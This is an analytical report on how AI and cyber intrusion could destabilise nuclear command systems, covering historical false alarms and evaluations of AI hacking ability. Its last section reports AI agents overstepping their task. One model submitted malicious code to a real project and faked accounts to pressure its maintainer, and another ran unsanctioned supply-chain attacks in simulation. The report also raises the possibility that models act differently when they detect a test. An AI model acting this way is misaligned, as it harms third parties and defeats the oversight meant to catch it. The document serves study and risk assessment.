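Acton thinks that a state under pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing command of them would be more likely to fire a few, hoping to frighten its opponent into backing down, than to attempt a disarming strike. It might also disperse its mobile missiles or issue nuclear threats, which would make later nuclear use more likely.

China feels this pressure more than the United States because it has a much smaller arsenal. Washington has also never accepted mutual vulnerability as the basis of its policy towards China, although it has with Russia. Perkovich and colleagues report that Chinese officials therefore worry about an American first strike that would leave China unable to retaliate. They could interpret any intrusion into their NC3 as an American attempt to disarm them, whoever was behind it.

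Governments find it harder to rule out a cyberattack than a missile attack. When a radar wrongly reports missiles, its operators learn of the error when none land. No comparable event shows whether a well-hidden intrusion has happened, so Acton argues that a state could conclude it was under attack merely because it believed in a rival's skill. If an old component fails, the technicians responsible for it may even prefer to blame a foreign hacker.

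The same fear can lead to dangerous decisions in peacetime. A state might authorise lower-level commanders to launch if they lose contact with headquarters, or remove the electronic locks on its weapons in case hackers use them to block a real order. Both precautions make retaliation more certain but also make an unauthorised launch easier.

Russian experts have disagreed about whether hackers could disable nuclear command. Arbatov and colleagues judged that Russia's isolated and protected systems were probably safe from cyberattack, but Sergey Rogov warned in 2016 that cyber weapons could paralyse an entire command system. Even a secure network prevents escalation only if leaders trust it, because they act on what they believe.

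AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut decision time to less than ten minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Investigators usually need far longer to explain an intrusion. Leaders under such pressure also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, before anyone has time to challenge them.

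A hacked network forces leaders to decide quickly only if they expect missiles to follow or have lost the sensors that would detect them. Otherwise, a president whose sensors detect no missiles can wait for technicians to investigate. China's leaders may have less time to wait than before. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reports that China's work on early warning is moving it towards launch-on-warning, which gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process the data.

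### The wrong culprit

In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that hackers had broken into military logistics and communications systems. Richard Clarke, a White House official quoted by Acton, said they "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were actually teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. A similar mistake about an intrusion into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems could be far more dangerous.

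Strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two others to fight. Some Americans in the Cold War imagined that China might fire nuclear weapons from a submarine so that Washington and Moscow would blame each other. Acton dismisses that plot as absurd because China would have suffered from the resulting war. But he thinks cyber operations make an accidental version plausible. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American NC3. If American defenders found Russian software there during a confrontation with China, they might blame China.

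Perkovich and colleagues list six possibilities for deception. A third party could pose as either China or the United States while attacking the other. Either country could also pose as a third party or use a proxy. Hackers have already used similar deceptions. Russian operators hijacked an Iranian group's tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries, and the attackers of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Investigators eventually traced both operations to Russia, but leaders in a nuclear crisis might have to decide how to respond before such an investigation ended.

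The 2021 list does not include an AI agent that strays beyond its orders. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack used novel AI capabilities. American officials might therefore not realise that a stray agent could be the cause.

Doubt about who is responsible can also restrain leaders, because a president who knows how often first guesses are wrong may choose a mild response. Acton leaves open which effect would be stronger. The outcome probably depends largely on whether the president has another possible explanation when the alarm comes.

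### How much one failure should alarm a leader

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how AI could change the meaning of a fault in a warning system. Suppose that on a tense day a president sees a 1% chance that a rival is preparing a strike, and then the links between the warning sensors and headquarters fail. A rival preparing a strike would try to cut the links, giving them a 50% chance of failing. Otherwise, ordinary faults would give them a 2% chance of failing.

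Over 10,000 such days, the rival would be preparing a strike on 100 days, and the links would fail on 50 of those. On the other 9,900 days, the links would fail 198 times for innocent reasons. Of the 248 failures, 50 would accompany a real threat, so one failure should raise the president's estimate from 1% to about 20%.

Now suppose AI makes innocent failures ten times as common, perhaps through faulty software, stray agents or amateur hackers with better tools. The links now fail on 1,980 harmless days but still on 50 of the dangerous ones, so a failure raises the estimate to only about 2.5%.

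If faults become ten times as frequent, each one should be less frightening, but the president also has ten times as many occasions to make a mistake. The number of mistakes stays level only if the president becomes one-tenth as likely to overreact to each fault. That likelihood could fall even further. A president who acts only when the danger exceeds 10% would overreact to all 198 innocent faults in the first case but to none of the 1,980 in the second.

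That reassuring result holds only if the president knows how common innocent failures have become. A president who still relies on the old figure will assume a 20% chance of attack in each of the 1,980 cases. AI may change the failure rate faster than officials can measure it, especially if the faults come from a rival's agents, whose errors only the rival can count. Frequent faults also hide the 50 real warnings among many more false ones.

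The estimate also depends on how suspicious the president was beforehand. The table shows the same calculation for a crisis in which the president already sees a 10% chance of a strike.

| Estimate before the failure | Estimate afterwards, if innocent failures are rare (2%) | Estimate afterwards, if they are common (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 20% | About 2.5% |
| 10% | About 74% | About 22% |

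In the crisis, the president's estimate is about 22% even after a failure of links known to be unreliable. That is slightly higher than the estimate after a failure of reliable links on the calmer day. The calming effect is therefore weakest in a crisis, when leaders most need it.

### Why each side has more to gain from protecting NC3 than power grids

American and Chinese leaders each have a selfish reason to want the other's nuclear command system to work. A government that has lost contact with its missile crews cannot stop an unauthorised launch, cancel a mistaken order or take back authority it has given to local commanders. Its rival would be the likely victim of any of these failures. Perkovich and colleagues report that many strategists think neither country would gain from crippling the other's nuclear command, except perhaps in the most extreme circumstances.

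Power grids create different incentives. In a war, a blackout could slow the rival's mobilisation or put pressure on its leaders without loosening their control of nuclear weapons. The threat of a blackout might also deter those leaders from starting a war. Each government wants its own grid to be safe but may want the option of disrupting the other's. The US government accuses China of preparing for such disruption in the hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon. If both governments want that option, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by keeping the ability to attack whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither had it.

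Nuclear command and critical infrastructure overlap as targets, because the Carnegie study counts the power supplies that support nuclear command as part of NC3. An attack on a civilian grid could look like the start of an attack on the command posts that draw power from it. A promise to leave NC3 alone would also protect some power stations, but the attacker would need to know which ones, and neither government wants to publish a list of them.

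A state that plans to destroy enemy nuclear forces in a war has less reason to leave its enemy's NC3 alone. Under such a plan, which strategists call damage limitation, the state would attack the enemy's weapons before launch and try to shoot down any that were launched. Acton notes that the United States openly says it would try to limit damage in a nuclear war, and that experts believe Russia has a similar doctrine. Access to enemy NC3 could reveal where mobile missiles are hiding or delay the order to fire them. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, because a state with enough time could find other ways to pass orders. A temporary "pause button" would still help the attacker, because it could destroy more missiles during the delay.

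Such a state wants its rival's command system to work in peacetime and to fail in a nuclear war. To be able to disable the system in a war, it has to break in during peacetime, which risks a misunderstanding long before any war.

These incentives help to explain a split in the Carnegie dialogue. Chinese participants generally welcomed the idea of a mutual promise not to intrude into core NC3. They said it would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its nuclear arsenal and keep it on higher alert. American experts largely thought the promise unwise or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, and they wanted to preserve ways of limiting its ability to escalate. They also doubted that Beijing would keep its word.

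China would also have given up less than the United States by making the promise. Chinese participants doubted that their country could attack American NC3 as effectively as the United States could attack China's. Their support is therefore good evidence that they feared American hacking, but weaker evidence that China would give up a capability it valued. As China's nuclear and cyber forces grow, its planners may come to see the same advantages in having access to a rival's NC3 that American planners do.

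### If leaders never let machines decide

Some critics think the whole subject rests on science fiction. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would surrender the most important decision of a lifetime to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders would be the least willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for projects on nuclear decisions.

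This is a strong argument against the fear that governments will routinely let AI order nuclear strikes, but it doesn't show that they never will. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Deterrence theorists have long recognised that a threat of automatic retaliation can be more believable than one that depends on a leader's nerve. Perkovich and colleagues recall the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system intended to allow automatic launch in extreme circumstances. A leader who feared dying in a surprise attack might want a similar system, for the same reason they might give launch authority to local commanders.

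Even if leaders always make the final decision themselves, they can still mistake espionage for an attack, hit a satellite without knowing its nuclear role, act too early or blame the wrong country. AI Frontiers accepts much of this and argues that AI makes war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times. Its preferred remedies include limits on hypersonic weapons. These limits would give leaders more time, but would not show who had hacked a command network or why.

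The theory identifies the mistakes leaders could make but does not predict how often they would make them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on crisis games, notes that research on cyber operations and nuclear weapons cannot yet show which paths to instability are more likely than others.

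## What is known about failures and AI use in nuclear command systems

The best-documented failures in nuclear command and warning systems are American false alarms in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983, and the loss of contact with 50 American missiles in 2010. None involved modern AI, and investigators didn't blame any of them on hackers. But an intruder could try to cause similar effects, so it matters how people found the errors and how long they took.

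### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false alarm came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and the software's output somehow crossed into the live warning display. Press reports instead blamed someone for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

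In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and detected none. Participants in an emergency conference concluded in under six minutes that there was no attack, and no nuclear forces went on alert.

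NORAD did launch ten fighters, and the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without Carter aboard. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 missiles. By this account, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned of the error. The six-minute timeline is better evidence, because Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story and Brown's memo doesn't mention the call.

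Within days, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the computer error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow found that reply unsatisfactory.

To fix the problem, NORAD moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

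### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a chip costing about 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the 3 June alarm from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, but more false numbers appeared, first at SAC and then at the Pentagon. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, which caused an airborne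 command post in the Pacific to take off. SAC ended its alert at 2:58.

The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce it. Officers closed their conference within four minutes, but SAC kept its crews on alert for another thirteen minutes.

The Senate investigation *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts.

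Podvig asks why it then took half an hour to end the incident. Officers could see that the satellites and radars showed nothing, yet they still gave weight to a screen of random digits, and their checklists had no step for distrusting it. Hart and Goldwater were more forgiving. They thought it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape and the crews could not attack without further orders. That is a fair defence of the first alert, but it is harder to defend the second, which SAC ordered while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error.

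Accounts also differ on how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO officials said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because a bomber can take off too early without starting a war. But Soviet officers might have seen such a takeoff, and a Pentagon official whom journalists questioned in 1980 would not rule out a chain reaction of alerts. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same false alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have led American officers to go further than they did.

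Afterwards NORAD stopped sending its test messages in the format of an attack warning and added software to compare each outgoing message with the original data. It also gave its officers a display of what they were transmitting, which they could not see before. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's numbers with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

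### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of validating such warnings, judged them false in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. By then an alert had automatically gone to the general staff.

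Forden, Podvig and Postol think in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the false alarm occurred because high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb such reflections. But near the autumn equinox, this angle meant that the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors.

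Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the system had flaws, and ground radars showed no sign of an attack, as Russia Matters recounts. His superiors later investigated him, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for equipment they had rushed into service. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle.

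The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is uncertain, because other officers would also have had to believe the warning, and Soviet planners had designed their forces mainly to retaliate after an attack had landed.

### Fifty silent missiles, 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, one-ninth of America's land-based force, for 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the control centres' routine status queries to the missiles had fallen out of sync and jammed the communication line. The crews diagnosed the problem themselves and isolated it.

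Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) reported that the same type of part had failed at two other missile sites, and that troops sent to inspect the silos found no sabotage.

Accounts conflict on whether the outage also took down the missiles' security systems. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) quoted an early press report that it had, but a Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that crews could still monitor the missiles' security throughout. The Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles. John Noonan, a former missile officer, was more concerned because in 300 shifts he had seen contact lost with a single missile perhaps three or four times, and one circuit board had now cut off 50.

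The outage disabled the crews' normal means of passing an order but, unlike the false alarms, involved no false report of an attack. The crews knew at once that they had lost contact, but not why, and during those 45 minutes a cyberattack might have looked much the same.

### Why people caught the errors

In each false alarm, officers could compare the report with evidence from other sources. The reports were also implausible, since one contained numbers from a broken chip that made no military sense, and another showed only five missiles, too few for a surprise attack.

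A capable intruder would try to avoid both weaknesses by faking a believable attack and showing the same numbers at every command post. The intruder would also have to falsify the data sent directly from the satellites and radars, or officers would see the kind of contradiction that exposed the earlier errors. Corrupting all those systems at once would be much harder than corrupting one. The old cases are therefore fairly good evidence that independent sensors protect against a single fault, whatever its cause, but poor evidence about a coordinated attack.

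Even in 1980 the checks were only partly independent. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data straight to all four major command posts, but the other radars reported only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, its officers had no direct access to data from the northern radars meant to detect such missiles.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers who handled false data well could have handled a real attack that began with false data. This question applies directly to hacking, because an enemy might not need to fake anything convincingly if enough nonsense made officers stop trusting their screens. But Podvig points out that officers trained to expect tampering may mistake a broken chip for the start of an attack.

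The cases cannot show how often such checks succeed. A complete failure might have led to nuclear war, so every case available for study ended safely. There is also no reliable count of the minor errors. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages that its own equipment generated, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year.

### What outsiders know about hacking

No successful intrusion into a working nuclear command system is publicly documented. In the nearest confirmed case, hackers who tampered with SolarWinds software in 2020 reached business computers at the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, but officials said the intrusion had not affected its national security work. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that Pentagon investigators had once found an electronic back door, but no intruder, in the Navy network that carries launch orders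 to submarines.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Spies want to stay hidden, and a government that finds one has reasons to keep quiet. Governments have concealed even accidental faults for years, sometimes decades. The Soviet alarm of 1983 remained secret until the early 1990s, and a brief American false alarm on 28 May 1980, a precursor of the June failures, became public only in 2012. If governments treated a hacked command network the same way, a breach in 2026 might not become public until the 2050s.

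Tests of other American weapons give reason for concern. Congress's auditors reported in October 2018 that, between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and controlled it within a day. In another case, developers had fixed only one of the twenty weaknesses found in an earlier test. The public report did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether any belonged to nuclear command. Some of the officials responsible for the systems dismissed the tests as unrealistic.

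Old equipment offers some protection from hackers. Until 2019, one American system for passing orders to nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks, which few attackers could have reached from outside. But isolation did not prevent the failures of 1979 and 1980. Modern networks can carry orders along more routes and make faults easier to spot, but they also give intruders more ways to get in and move between systems.

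Attackers could also get in through suppliers, which the military has long relied on. In 1981 GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's warning system, which eight contractors had helped to develop. The military cannot check every part of such a system itself. The repeated circuit-board failures around 2010 were apparently accidental, but they show how a flaw in one common component can appear at several missile bases. A supplier's compromised software update could spread in the same way.

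Satellites are hard to replace because they give the earliest warning of a missile launch. Su and colleagues note that weapons able to damage them could also threaten surveillance and secure communications. Their report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also describes physical attacks that involved AI. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, warning aircraft and strategic bombers. In May 2025, India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear.

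Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that leaders can show restraint after attacks on or near nuclear command, at least when they know who is responsible. They would not know this after a hidden cyberattack.

### Where states are reported to use AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop of thirty officials and experts held in Washington in February 2025. The participants broadly agreed that AI was already present in parts of American nuclear command, mainly early warning and signal processing.

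The workshop contradicts Shanahan, who saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3, partly because it counted "classic AI". This is software that follows rules written by people, such as programs that combine warning data from several command centres. Participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, but did not know whether it was considering generative models like ChatGPT. Claims that nuclear command "already uses AI" may therefore refer to software similar to what NORAD ran decades ago.

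American commanders want to use more AI. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people, as Shanahan reports. The workshop's participants knew of no agreed American method for deciding which uses were safe. They also thought that much of the existing equipment was too old to run AI soon, which leaves some time to write rules before engineers install AI.

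Participants ranked the possible uses by risk. They worried little about software that predicts when a part will fail, since people have time to check its advice. They also considered early warning a lower-stakes use, at least where older kinds of AI only combine data. This is surprising because every false alarm described above arose in early warning. They worried more about the use of AI for planning, targeting and advising decision-makers.

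Much less is public about China. Su and colleagues at SIPRI describe a growing Chinese network of satellites and radars, including some designed to detect stealth aircraft. Analysts believe that joint command posts combine the data. AI could help with that work, but they had seen no evidence directly linking it to the Chinese programme. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has put the force's reaction time at "within a few minutes", which fits the reported move towards launch-on-warning.

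Chinese experts also fear that better AI image analysis could help the United States find the mobile missiles China relies on for retaliation. Workshop participants said that each country assumes the other is pursuing AI to gain a nuclear advantage. That assumption is hard to disprove because there is so little public evidence, and it could encourage both countries to adopt AI sooner than they otherwise would.

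The evidence on Russia is thinner still. Western studies that the SIPRI researchers reviewed found broad agreement among Russian experts that people should remain central to decisions on nuclear use. Russia inherited Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand". According to the National Security Archive, it could send launch orders by rocket if leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding, but a few officers in a bunker had to take the last step. The design shows that Soviet planners accepted considerable automation long before modern AI, but it does not show what Russia has added since.

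### Better filters and corrupted data

AI could help prevent failures like those of the past. Software that watches for unusual behaviour might have noticed a circuit board deteriorating before it cut off 50 missiles. A model trained on years of satellite images might recognise sunlight on clouds, and other models could help verify that messages are genuine. But NORAD dealt with the 1980 fault without AI, by changing a message format and comparing outgoing messages with their source. The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether a simpler upgrade or a change in doctrine could bring the same benefit as AI at less risk.

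The old records also show how unbalanced a warning model's training data would be. From January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes and another 147 about possible threats to North America, none of which concerned a real attack. A developer would have thousands of harmless examples but only missile tests and simulations to represent an attack.

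Even if a new AI filter handled all the harmless events of those eighteen months without a false alarm, it might still cause as many as two false alarms a year. By a statistical rule of thumb, a record with no errors is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three errors over a period of the same length. The trial also would not test how the filter would handle a real attack, or an enemy who had studied it and designed signals to deceive it.

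Developers can make up for the lack of real attack data with simulated attacks, but the model then learns its designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like. An enemy could also poison the simulated data. NORAD was able to trace its 1979 false alarm to a test scenario, though not to establish how the scenario reached the live display. If a poisoned model caused a false alarm, there might be no single false message to find, only a tendency in the model to misread certain signals.

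Automation bias makes such errors harder to catch. Workshop participants cited research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine's good advice. People also lose skills that they leave to machines. An analyst's reaction also depends on how the system presents its findings. A green box reading "missile fueling identified" will probably cause less alarm than a flashing red box announcing launch preparations.

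The SAC officers of June 1980 relied too heavily on a display far cruder than anything AI would produce. Podvig suspects that an AI-generated picture of an attack would be harder to dismiss, especially if NORAD's own staff could not explain how the software had produced it. Petrov doubted the warning he received partly because he knew his system's faults. Officers who work with a model that is almost always right will have fewer chances to learn how it fails. They will need sensor data that has not passed through the model, and a procedure that lets them act on their doubts.

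## What tests show AI models can do against industrial systems

Researchers study how much AI would help a skilled attacker by giving AI models hacking tasks under controlled conditions. The recorded failures in nuclear command cannot show this, because none involved a skilled attacker. Most public tests use office networks, and only a few involve industrial equipment.

### Attack plans on paper

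Frenos, which sells security products for industrial networks, published one of the larger sets of tests in October 2026. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company's researchers gave ten AI models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked each to work out the steps to a set objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan.

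Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered at the frontier of AI capability, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250, and the gaps between their scores are too wide to be due to chance. Skill may not fully explain the gaps, because some models may have refused to plan attacks, and refusals would presumably have counted as failures. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low scorers lacked skill or had stronger safeguards.

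A plan that looks sound on paper may still fail in a plant, for example because a password has changed. The models also started with information that a real attacker would have to gather. Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results, so it would be better to know the models' names and the rules for judging a plan before relying on the 90% figure.

The study may understate the danger in one respect. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers had guided the models with fairly simple software, known as a harness, and that a better one could have raised their scores. A test by the consultancy Booz Allen supports this. It ranked 18 models by hacking ability, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth, 67 points behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. With a harness that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece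 of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A government that watched only the few highest-ranked models could miss the danger from a lower-ranked model with a good harness.

### One real controller

Forescout, another security company, used a physical device. Its researchers already had a working attack on one type of PLC, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar type. Claude's version ran the researchers' own code on the controller without a password. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, September 2026) reports that water utilities are among the users of such controllers.

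Claude spent long periods on false leads and needed a lot of help from the researchers, who had to correct it, supply technical details and switch to a stronger version of the model. The final stage alone took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in model usage. Forescout conceded that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

The hard part was getting the attack to work. Once it did, Claude wrote two harmless demonstration programs for the controller in 12 minutes. If a later model can do that part alone, attackers could repeat the work on other controllers with little effort. Models have already made that kind of progress with ordinary software. In 2025, 93% of the 50 models that Forescout tested failed to develop a working attack, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* A year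 later, half of the models tested produced a simple one unaided. Forescout's PLC test used Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so it probably understates what the newest models can do.

The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack so they could control the PLC remotely. One of its attempts accidentally disabled the device for good. If an intelligence service's agent made the same mistake inside a foreign power station, engineers there would find disabled equipment and foreign software, and would have good reason to suspect sabotage. Human hackers also break things by accident, and one case doesn't establish how often agents would. But Forescout considers an authorised agent that takes the wrong action a more immediate risk than an agent that decides on its own to attack a controller.

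### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether advanced AI models can carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that a model has to attack without human help. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two of these ranges, one corporate and one industrial. The models got further with more computing power, and the researchers saw no sign of this effect levelling off.

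The table gives the best results on those two ranges and on a harder one that AISI introduced later. The first two rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the third from its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | What it simulates | Complete attacks | What made the attack easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small office network, with an attack of 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 runs; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 | Attacker already inside; no defences; a weak route left in on purpose |
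| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, with an attack of 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | Attacker already inside; no defences |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured office network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, none | More internal access than AISI had intended; no security team on watch |

Cooling Tower is the test most relevant to power and water. Three successes in ten runs show that a model can complete the attack, but not how reliably, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Mythos had both failed. The Decoder reported that they got stuck among the office computers that lead to the industrial control system, so models that are better at breaking into office networks would probably do better on Cooling Tower too.

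Models have improved most clearly at attacking office networks. Zero Energy is a test range that imitates the office network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run, typically in 15.4 hours and for $168, while its predecessor needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

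The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical", the highest level on the company's cyber risk scale. One way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. Because of a setup mistake, the models started roughly where an attacker with a foothold but no login details would. The network had automatic security controls, but no people watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users, which gave the models less to search but fewer mistakes to exploit. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. This last limit matters less for rivalry between governments, because an intelligence service could use an open-weight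 model or build its own.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the missing security team matters. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 90% of the time and cannot retry, it would finish about 3% of its runs. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%, so a modest gain in reliability can make a rare success common. If a security team also has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, the 72% falls to about 14%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, and real defenders may not react in time, so the true figures could be very different.

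Commercial products are also harder to break than one might expect from the Zero Energy result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, up sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol's 14% and 15% but still far from reliable.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight in about 14 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but AISI could not measure by how much because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

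Open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon gain similar skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra may be available in the first half of 2027, although AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in capability so quickly.

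Both open-weight models in that study, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. American investigators who found traces of one in a power company's network would learn little about the attacker from the model's origin, because a criminal in any country could have downloaded it. In a crisis, though, officials might well treat the traces as evidence against Beijing.

### Agents that acted without being told to

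The ranges measure what a model can do when asked to attack. In several incidents in 2026, models attacked or entered real systems that were not their targets.

In July, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

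AISI later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A model that can recognise harm when asked may therefore still cause it during a task. Because the researchers described the target rather than forbidding the attack, the result doesn't show that a direct order would fail.

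Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. They may show the same restraint outside tests, or they may behave differently when they detect signs of one. An intelligence service that tested an agent on a practice network before using it on a real one would face the same uncertainty.

Models from more than one company have shown this behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran cyber tests on it in an environment simulated entirely by another AI model, so nothing it did could reach a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out attacks outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other organisations will later install, and an intruder could use one to get into a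 military network.

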